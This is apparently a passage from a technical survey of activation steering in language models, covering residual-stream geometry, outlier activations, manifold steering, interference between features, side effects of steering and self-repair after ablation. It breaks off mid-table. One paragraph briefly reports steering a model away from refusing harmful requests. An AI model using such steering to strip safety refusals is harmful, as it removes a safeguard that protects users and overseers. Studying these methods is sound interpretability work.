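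A raw coefficient that suits an early layer is therefore likely to be too weak at a late one. An added vector also loses relative strength in later layers. Under the √L rule, a vector added with c = 0.5 at layer 20 of an 80-layer model has c = 0.25 at the top, because the stream has doubled in length while the vector's length has stayed the same. A vector added with c = 0.5 at layer 3 of a 12-layer model also ends at 0.25. Under this rule, the dilution depends on the relative depth at which the vector is added, not on the number of layers in the model.

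That weakens, but doesn't refute, the guess by Ali and colleagues that a vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. Later layers also respond to the vector, and real models are less regular than the rule implies. For example, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the way layers' contributions align with the existing residual stream changes abruptly about halfway through the layers.

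### A few very large coordinates

Length can be an unreliable yardstick because, in some models, a few coordinates account for most of it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are huge values in one coordinate at very few token positions, from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many positions. It found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B version, none of which shared a coordinate with a massive activation. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), the extreme values in the residual stream occur at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They appear in the shallow layers, persist through the middle layers and fade near the end.

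Activations vary greatly in size between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, while the largest in Llama 3 8B were 30 to 40, in its final layers.

One large entry shared by two activations can give them a high cosine even when their other entries are unrelated. Cosine, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Suppose two activations each have 1,000 entries, chosen at random to be +1 or −1. Both have length 32, and their cosine is close to 0. Setting the first entry of each to 100 raises their length to 105 and their cosine to 0.91, although the other 999 entries haven't changed. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), a study of image models, proves that two such vectors converge in direction as the shared entry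 grows.

The same entry distorts relative strength. A steering vector of length 10.5 that leaves the first entry alone has c = 0.1 against the whole activation but 0.33 against the other 999 entries. If those entries carry the information about the text, the vector disturbs it about three times as much as you would expect from c. Using the same c for every model therefore doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, particularly when the models come from different families. Including the first token when measuring the average length of activations could cause a similar error, because massive activations often occur there.

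Steering vectors can inherit the large coordinates too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a direction for negation in each of four languages from Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Single coordinates dominated the length of these directions. In the 4B and 12B models, they made the directions for different languages look much more similar than they otherwise were. In the 1B model, the outlier was uneven across languages and made the directions look less similar. The researchers set the coordinate to zero before computing cosines. Without this step, similarity between languages could appear to change with model size when only one coordinate had changed.

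### Does a straight push leave the region that activations occupy?

Many researchers believe that a model's natural activations fill only a curved, low-dimensional part of the available space, but "low-dimensional" can be misleading. *Model Internal Sleuthing* counted how many directions account for 50 to 90% of the variation in activations. In models with outlier coordinates, whose values are huge, one or two directions were enough in the middle layers, but that mostly reflects the outliers. Models without them, such as Llama 3 8B, needed hundreds of directions, which is a small fraction of the width of 4,096 but still a large number.

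The evidence for curvature is better for particular concepts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days form a loop in calendar order. If they were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, away from every day's average.

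The team then moved between pairs of days in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step they replaced the model's activation with the point on the path and recorded the answer. Along the curve, probability passed through the days in order. On the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The team scored each path by how far its answers strayed from the model's normal range. The straight path scored 0.93 for weekdays and 13.49 for people's ages, compared with 0.34 and 5.21 for the curved path. Over four tasks, which also included months and letters, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far on average.

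They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the model's answers change in the natural way. The paths they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the curve, the weekday paths scored 0.77 and the straight line 0.42. For ages, the scores were only 0.47 and 0.24.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts numbers from a normal distribution. The researchers started from activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100 and steered straight towards activations for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve formed by the activations moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

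These results matter most to someone who wants a partial change. In the weekday experiment both paths end at the same place, so a researcher who only wants the model to answer Thursday can use the straight one. The straight path goes wrong at halfway strengths, and pushing past the end could take it outside the loop. The tasks all have an obvious order, and Wurgaft and colleagues did not test traits such as refusal, which may have no comparable curve. They also tested only one size of language model.

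*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost certainly differs from the activation that any prompt would produce. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so natural activations are separate points in a continuous space, and the chance that a steered activation lands exactly on one is zero. The theorem isn't limited to small models. However, it applies even when the added vector is too small to change a single word of the output, so it doesn't measure how far steering moves activations from natural ones or how much harm that does.

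Mishra and colleagues tested three models from different families, each with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. For a given set of activations, they searched for the prompt whose activations came closest, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations. It found no match for steered ones, although the nearest tokens usually still spelled out the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. So when a model was steered away from refusing a harmful request, its activations stayed closer to those of that request than to those of any harmless request of the same length, but they were well away from those of any real prompt. The researchers used only small models because the search takes a lot of compute, so it is unknown whether these distances change with model size.

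### Flat responses and sudden changes

Leaving the usual region doesn't always have an immediate effect. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports an experiment that rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When the rotation started from an artificial random activation instead, the predictions began to change at once. An added perpendicular vector would need c = 0.84 to turn the activation by 40°.

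*Activation plateaus* (2025) examined this flatness in GPT-2 Large by blending the activations of two prompts that differ only in their last token. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, then switched rapidly to the second's. Each additional layer between the blend and the measurement made the switch sharper. Freezing the outputs of the MLP layers removed the flat stretches, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation behaved almost the same way, so the rescaling described above is not necessary for the flat stretches.

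The main comparison across model sizes comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They blended activations after the first layer for 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, in OLMo at 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. As the blend shifted from one passage to the other, the output changed more abruptly in the larger models of both families. This change also became more abrupt during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to the blend. Extra layers could explain the difference in OLMo, where the smaller model has 16 and the larger 32, but not the difference between Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, which both have 28.

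If steering vectors behaved like these blends, larger models would offer less gradual control, with little effect over a range of strengths and then a sudden change. This may not explain why the useful range of strengths narrowed and disappeared as the Gemma 3 models grew in the owl experiment, because Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as a notable exception to their results. By contrast, Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B responded to a wider range of coefficients than the 8B model, with a curve of much the same shape. The blends also differ from ordinary steering because they run between unrelated texts and start right after the first layer, whereas steering usually acts at later layers. When Janiak and colleagues started the blends after layer 7 in Qwen2 1.5B, the switch was smoother.

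The effect of an added vector also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated layer-2 activations towards differences in means for concepts such as wealth, gender and particular languages. In Gemma 2 9B, rotating towards the wealth and gender directions changed later activations more than rotating by the same angle in random directions. This fits the finding that GPT-2 small withstood rotations of 40° in random directions, while the Paris vector ruined a story at 19°, though those figures come from different models and measures.

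Their main question was whether a mixture of two such directions works as well as either alone. They fitted the equation

x₁^p + x₂^p = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are the parts of the push along each direction, as fractions of what that direction needs on its own to produce a large change. If p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same total push as either alone. If p is higher, the mixture needs more. Random directions gave an average p of 2.03 and differences in means gave 2.42, while directions from a sparse autoencoder came in between at 2.28. The difference is statistically clear but modest, because at p = 2.42 an even mixture needs only about 6% more push.

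Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models suppress small stray signals while staying responsive to real features. They also consider other explanations, including general robustness and the possibility that later layers tend to pull activations back towards their usual region. The result for differences in means held in six models, including Gemma 2 9B, so at least one Gemma model has the flat stretches. The models range from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, but each belongs to a different family, so the results can't establish a trend with size.

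### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for steering with a vector is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In 2024, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, divided it into two claims. The first is that a model represents a combination of concepts as the sum of their vectors, and the second is that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the concept. The loop that weekdays form in activation space does not clearly contradict the hypothesis, because a linear classifier can still read the day from its position on the loop.

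In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges both claims with vectors he trained on common language models by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps until it produces the desired output. In the first experiment, he added the same vector at different strengths. Each strength steered for one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not for the others. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for a third task unrelated to either.

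Normalisation may help explain the first result. As α grows, the rescaled activation moves along an arc from its original direction towards the direction of the added vector. The four strengths are four points on that arc, and the architecture does not force later layers to treat them as weaker and stronger versions of the same thing. If the arc crosses several of the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues describe, the output could change completely at each boundary. Hewitt's experiments do not test this explanation.

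It is less clear how much vectors trained to have an unusual property show about everyday steering. A vector in a typical modern model has thousands of adjustable entries, so training has plenty of room to find one with the property the researcher asked for. A difference in means is computed from examples of one behaviour, without such a search. Bas and Novak saw traits fade at high coefficients, which is a failure of scaling but not a switch to a new task. Adding two directions together also works in some cases. In Gemma 2 9B, combining a poverty direction with a female direction led the model to continue a sentence with a story about a homeless woman.

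Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He sees no reason to call differences in means or sparse-autoencoder directions more natural, and he argues that trained vectors steer better. He invites critics to define "natural" formally and accepts that some definition may exclude his counterexamples. He also grants that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. His counterexamples refute the hypothesis as a general rule about directions, but they don't show how often ordinary steering vectors break it.

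People who use steering therefore need to test vectors together even if each works alone, and to retest a vector whenever they change its strength.

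## Why can one added vector disturb many computations at once?

All components in later layers take their input from the same residual stream, so adding a vector to that stream changes the input of every one of them. The harm depends on how strongly each component responds to the vector's direction. Larger models have more components that could respond, but their wider streams leave more room to keep unrelated features apart.

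### How many components read the stream

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, a total of 156 components that read from the residual stream. Llama 3 70B has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, a total of 5,200. A vector added halfway through the layers reaches half of these components, or 78 in the small model and 2,600 in the large one.

Most components that read the residual stream use only part of it. When an attention head computes which earlier positions to attend to, it first compresses the stream at its own position to 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, or 128 in Llama 3 70B. This step discards any part of the stream perpendicular to the directions it uses. Those directions span a twelfth of the stream's dimensions in GPT-2 small and a sixty-fourth in Llama 3 70B, so a typical head in the larger model picks up less of a random vector.

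Few of the components that read an added vector matter for any one task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons is enough to control subject-verb agreement. An added vector harms that ability only if it changes the activations of those neurons, or something they depend on, enough to change the answer. The number of components that read the vector is therefore the number of places where a side effect could start, but it is a poor guide to how many side effects will occur.

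### Superposition and interference

The standard account of how unrelated features come to disturb each other is a toy network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network has to squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use nearly the same network and write it as

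h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of n features, and most of these strengths are zero. The vector h is a compressed version of x with only m entries, and y is the attempt to recover x. Each row of W is the direction that stores one feature. The bias b shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If only feature j is active, with strength 1, the raw reading for feature i is the dot product of their two directions. Unless the directions are perpendicular, this product is nonzero and gives feature i a false signal, called interference. Some interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, but it does little harm if features are rarely active together, because the bias and ReLU can remove small false signals.

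The toy network can store five features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, labelled A to E in order. Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. If only A is active, the raw readings are therefore 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying ReLU leaves only A's reading above zero.

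Suppose that C is active and a researcher steers towards A by adding A's arrow. The raw readings become 0.19 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.19 for C, and −0.5 for D and E. After the bias and ReLU, only B is left, though neither the input nor the researcher supplied it. A and C would almost never have been active together in training, so training did little to make the network handle the combination correctly. Steering creates such combinations all the time because it usually adds the same vector at every token, whatever the text is about.

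### Does a wider stream reduce interference?

A real residual stream has far more than two dimensions. In a stream of width m, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√m, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.011 in Llama 3 70B. Careful placement can't do much better, because when there are many more vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least about 1/√m, according to a proof cited by Liu and colleagues. An arrangement in which every pair achieves this minimum can hold at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, or about 295,000 in GPT-2 small and 34 million in Llama 3 70B. By this measure, the larger model could store over 100 times as many features with less than a third of the overlap.

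Liu and colleagues also measured overlaps in four families of real models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature, represented by its vector in the output layer. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as the theory predicts. But a larger model probably stores more concepts, while its vocabulary need not be larger, so the measurement can't show how overlap changes when the number of stored features also grows.

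Nobody knows how many features a large model stores. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but they chose that number. MLP neurons are easier to count, and each one adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of these neurons, or 48 per dimension of the stream, while Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million, or 280 per dimension.

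| Overlap with an added vector | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine with one unrelated direction | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Sum of squared cosines with all neurons' output vectors, if random | 48 | 280 |
| Cosine with a related feature (illustrative) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An added vector should disturb a wider model less if later layers ignore small errors, because then only the size of each overlap matters, but more if small errors add up, because then their sum matters. Both predictions assume that directions are random, which is unlikely for related features. For example, the direction for flattery may partly align with the direction for agreeing with the user. Extra width wouldn't remove an overlap that reflects a real connection, so side effects on related behaviours could persist at any size.

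The benefit of width also depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose that k features are active, each with strength s, in nearly perpendicular directions. The activation then has length s√k, and a steering vector of relative strength c has length cs√k. An unrelated feature picks up about 1/√m of that. Relative to s, the strength of a feature that is really active, the false signal is

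c√(k/m)

With c = 0.5 and k = 100, this gives 0.18 in GPT-2 small and 0.055 in Llama 3 70B. If k grew in proportion to width, the result would stay at 0.18.

There is some evidence that k does grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the 270-million-parameter model to 286,000 in the 27-billion-parameter one, although the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose in the three other families tested, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

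The larger Gemma model has 62 layers and the smaller has 18, so the number per layer grew about sixfold, while the width grew about eightfold, from 640 to 5,376. If we use neurons as a crude stand-in for features, the false signal would fall by only about 16% between the two models, compared with 65% if k stayed fixed. On this estimate, most of the protection that width offers disappears.

### Measured effects on other behaviours

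Experiments can show whether side effects look like accidents of geometry or real connections between behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy and taking the initiative, and built a difference-in-means vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. The team applied each of these at five strengths that kept the text fluent and collected answers to 96 prompts. Another language model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

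Steering one behaviour significantly shifted about 22 others in Gemma 3 4B, 32 in Gemma 3 12B and 33 in Qwen2.5 7B. The median shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points.

The rise from 22 to 32 side effects within Gemma is weak evidence that side effects increase with size, because the larger model could be steered more strongly before its text degenerated, with coefficients of up to 0.1 compared with 0.06. A wider range produces larger shifts, and more of them pass a significance test, so Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model. Qwen2.5 7B also had as many side effects as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

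Random vectors had almost no effect, changing the scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the normal strength. A random vector reaches exactly the same components as a behaviour vector, so if side effects came mainly from accidental overlap with unrelated features, random vectors should produce them too. The result therefore suggests that accidental overlap is not the main cause, although the check covered only six combinations of behaviours. GPT-2 small also tolerates large random rotations, which supports the same conclusion.

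In all three models, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Steering tended to make answers either terser or more elaborate, with more explanation and examples. Many of the 67 scores therefore reflected the same broad change. Answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, and about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged when the team removed the main pattern.

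Cosine similarity between steering vectors was a poor predictor of which behaviours would shift, explaining at most 23% of the variation even after several corrections. It is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why steering towards one behaviour often affected a second differently from how steering towards the second affected the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. A low cosine with the refusal direction, which researchers use as a check, did not indicate that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

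Tracking how the next few layers transformed a vector was more informative. Ong and colleagues fitted a linear approximation of those layers on ordinary text, passed each steering vector through it, and compared the result with probes for the other behaviours. Among the 10% of effects that this method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The size of an effect depended more on which behaviour the team measured than on which one they steered, so some behaviours seem easy to disturb with almost any meaningful vector. One weakness is that a language model assigned the scores, and its rankings agreed well with a human rater's on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

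Side effects also vary between models in ways that size doesn't obviously explain. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found the largest unintended shifts in social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and in moral judgement. These shifts exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other models. Steering related to hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right, so testing a vector in one model may not reveal even the direction of its side effects in another.

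*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally increases both the change in the target behaviour and the side effects. In the two models it evaluated, any activation-steering method that changed the target behaviour more than a written prompt also caused larger side effects overall.

### When related behaviours respond separately

Behaviours that sound like one trait can respond to quite different vectors. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models as they answered questionnaires about their attitude to risk and as they made choices in tasks that involved risk.

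Vectors built from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the choices in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed the choices in all 16 tests and left the questionnaire answers within the range that random vectors produced. The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular.

Vectors built from instructions about the task initially seemed to move both, though weakly. Much of this effect came from wording, such as cues about quantity. Removing twelve directions linked to such cues left these vectors with only 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

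The team then added one vector of each kind at the same time. Reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When the team reversed the sign of the questionnaire vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77%. Both vectors entered the same stream and passed through the same later layers, yet the researchers could control their effects almost independently. A shared stream therefore doesn't force two behaviours to change together. Because a steered model's reports can differ from its behaviour, asking it about itself is a poor check for side effects. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study that found a similar gap in people, whose answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with each other but only weakly with what they did in behavioural tasks.

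### Evidence from individual neurons

The pentagon example implies that a model may bundle unrelated things just because it lacks space. Researchers often cited neurons as evidence, since a single neuron can fire on several seemingly unrelated inputs. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output.

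Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It is a linear map, fitted separately for each layer. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

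In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If that also holds for added vectors, a vector is unlikely to take on an unrelated meaning in later layers just because they come later. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

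*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and routes each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known neurons with mixed meanings, which were found in an image model.

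These findings make arbitrary bundling less plausible, but the stream still has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of the neurons' output vectors can be mutually perpendicular. Each neuron can have a clear meaning while its output still overlaps with thousands of others. The 1% figure describes what a neuron adds to the stream, so it doesn't measure interference, which happens when a later component reads the sum.

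### Does the shared stream explain failures in larger models?

Side effects are possible because many later components read from the same residual stream, but the number of these components doesn't explain well how many side effects occur. Random vectors reach all of them and do very little. The damage seems to come mostly from vectors that represent information that later layers use, because changing that information alters several behaviours that depend on it. Larger models might have more behaviours that depend on the same information, or they might separate behaviours more cleanly. A comparison of two Gemma models over different ranges of steering strength can't establish which is true.

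Interference explains even less about why steering sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. It could help explain why the larger Gemma 3 models became incoherent in the owl experiment, but not why they hadn't answered "owl" before they became incoherent.

Researchers could test the role of accidental interference by adding random vectors to several sizes of one model family and recording the relative strength at which the text starts to degrade. If accidental interference grows with size, that strength should fall as the models get larger. If that strength stays level or rises while behaviour vectors do more damage in larger models, the cause lies in how later layers use what those vectors represent.

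## Do later layers or the model's own output undo an intervention?

Later layers could undo an intervention by offsetting the change within a single forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. The model could also undo it over the course of its output, because it reads its own earlier text as input and can correct itself in what it writes next. When a researcher removes a component, later layers often partly compensate, but they tend to amplify an added vector instead of cancelling it. Models do sometimes correct themselves as they write, but only one of the five tested for this recovered more than 1% of the time.

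### The "drowning out" hypothesis

Ali and colleagues suspected that larger models "drown out" a steering vector, reasoning by analogy that the longer a person thinks, the less any single thought matters. They didn't test this suspicion.

The analogy fits transformers poorly, because the vector stays in the residual stream however many layers follow. Its effect can shrink in only three ways: later components can write in the opposite direction, the stream can grow so that the vector makes up a smaller part of it, or other components can supply the original information again, so that the layers that use it receive two conflicting signals. Under the √L rule, growth alone doesn't weaken the effect more in deeper models. Depth itself would matter only if the extra layers wrote against the vector or resupplied the original information.

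Measurements in ordinary language models mostly show that the change made by steering grows in later layers. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), which steers one model into several expert roles, the angle between the steered and unsteered activations of the last token rose from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the final one. If the change is perpendicular to the unsteered activation, angles of 12° and 40° mean that its length is 0.21 and 0.84 times that of the activation. If the later layers had not responded to the steering vector while the residual stream doubled in length, the angle would have fallen to about 6°.

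*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports similar growth in Pythia models. When an intervention changed only an activation's direction, the distance between the altered and unaltered activations was almost 25 times as large at the final layer as at the layer where the intervention was made. When an intervention of equal size changed only the activation's length, the distance grew about eightfold, partly because normalisation absorbs changes in length. These are absolute distances, and activations also get longer in later layers, so the growth relative to activation length is smaller.

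A change that grows through later layers isn't necessarily the intended one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers to improve a model's reasoning, then tracked how an early vector shifted activations in later layers. That shift soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for the later layers, although steering at any of the layers improved performance about equally. The later layers had turned the early vector's effect into a different change that also improved reasoning.

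In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested persistence more directly. They built vectors for word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added each vector at layer 7 or 8 and subtracted it at a later layer, leaving in place the changes it had caused in between. In all 14 cases, the intended effect disappeared unless they waited to subtract the vector until layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The effect therefore still depended on the vector itself at least ten layers after it was added. But the two vectors whose size they report were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the prompts, so the effect of a smaller vector might not last as well.

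Later layers can cancel steering in at least one kind of model, the diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage over many steps. These models internally represent how far the process has got, and *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) steered that estimate at layer 6. By the final layers, a probe gave nearly the same reading as without steering, except when the estimate had been steered towards an extreme value. One possible reason is that the model can recompute its progress from the unfinished passage, which would be the third of the routes above. There may be no such independent source from which to recompute a personality trait or a refusal.

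A proper test of the hypothesis would track vectors of equal relative strength through the layers of small and very large models from one family. Until someone runs that test, "drowning out" describes the weaker results in Llama 2 without explaining them.

### Self-repair after ablation

Compensation is much better documented for ablation. It first appeared in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, which copy the right name, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy it instead.

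*Copy Suppression* (2023) shows that two kinds of head repair this circuit. Backup heads copy a name, while negative heads lower its score. When the name movers have already promoted a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy the right name more and the negative heads suppress it less, and both changes raise its score.

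McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the replacement. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason models learn backups.

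Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the part of that score which the head supplies without help from later components. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it, and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

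Researchers have found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was partial on average and varied widely between tokens. After an attention head was ablated, later components might restore almost none of its contribution, or they might restore more than the head had supplied, which improved the prediction. This makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a component contributes. Self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair.

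### Where the repair comes from

Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation. A head with a large direct effect usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output shortens the stream vector. The final normalisation step then divides by a smaller length, which magnifies what is left, including other components' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Setting a head's output to zero changes the length most, which is another reason to prefer replacing it with its average or with its output on another prompt.

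Another part comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't prevent this by switching off a fixed set.

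The backup heads need a different explanation, because they take on work that they weren't doing before. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer improves where it can. If an early head has done a job, later heads that could do it have nothing to add. When they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers receive, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports this explanation. But some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't cover everything.

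Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that nothing reacts to the damage at all. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each later component supported the right verdict. The results roughly followed a straight line:

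E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. A component with own = 0 and γ = −0.5 lowers the right verdict by 0.5 in the intact model. When λ falls to 0, it contributes nothing, and this gain of 0.5 is counted as repair in an ablation study, although the component follows the same rule in both cases. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between.

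The evidence for a standing opposition is good in this task, but the team chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so we can't infer from these 52 components how common opposition is in general. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes, and the other three remain unexplained. The team also attributes at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a head shortens the residual stream vector, while reversing a signal may not.

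If the rule also holds when a researcher strengthens a signal, a component that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that arrives would leave 30% of any steering vector added along that direction, whatever its size. Steering would then need a larger coefficient, but later layers would never cancel it completely. Ahmad and colleagues tested for linearity only between λ = −1 and +1, and the response levelled off when they went well past −1, so later layers could cancel a smaller proportion of a strong vector.

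### Does self-repair grow with model size?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models repaired less of the damage from ablation than smaller ones did, which suggests that scale does not make models better at undoing interventions. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task, using six Pythia models. Removing the same number of heads would do more damage in some models than in others, so they adjusted each ablation until it removed about 0.8 from the gap between the two names' scores. They then measured how much of that 0.8 the output lost, first with the rest of the model free to respond and then with the backup heads frozen at their normal output.

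| Pythia model | Removed | Lost at the output | Share repaired | Lost with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
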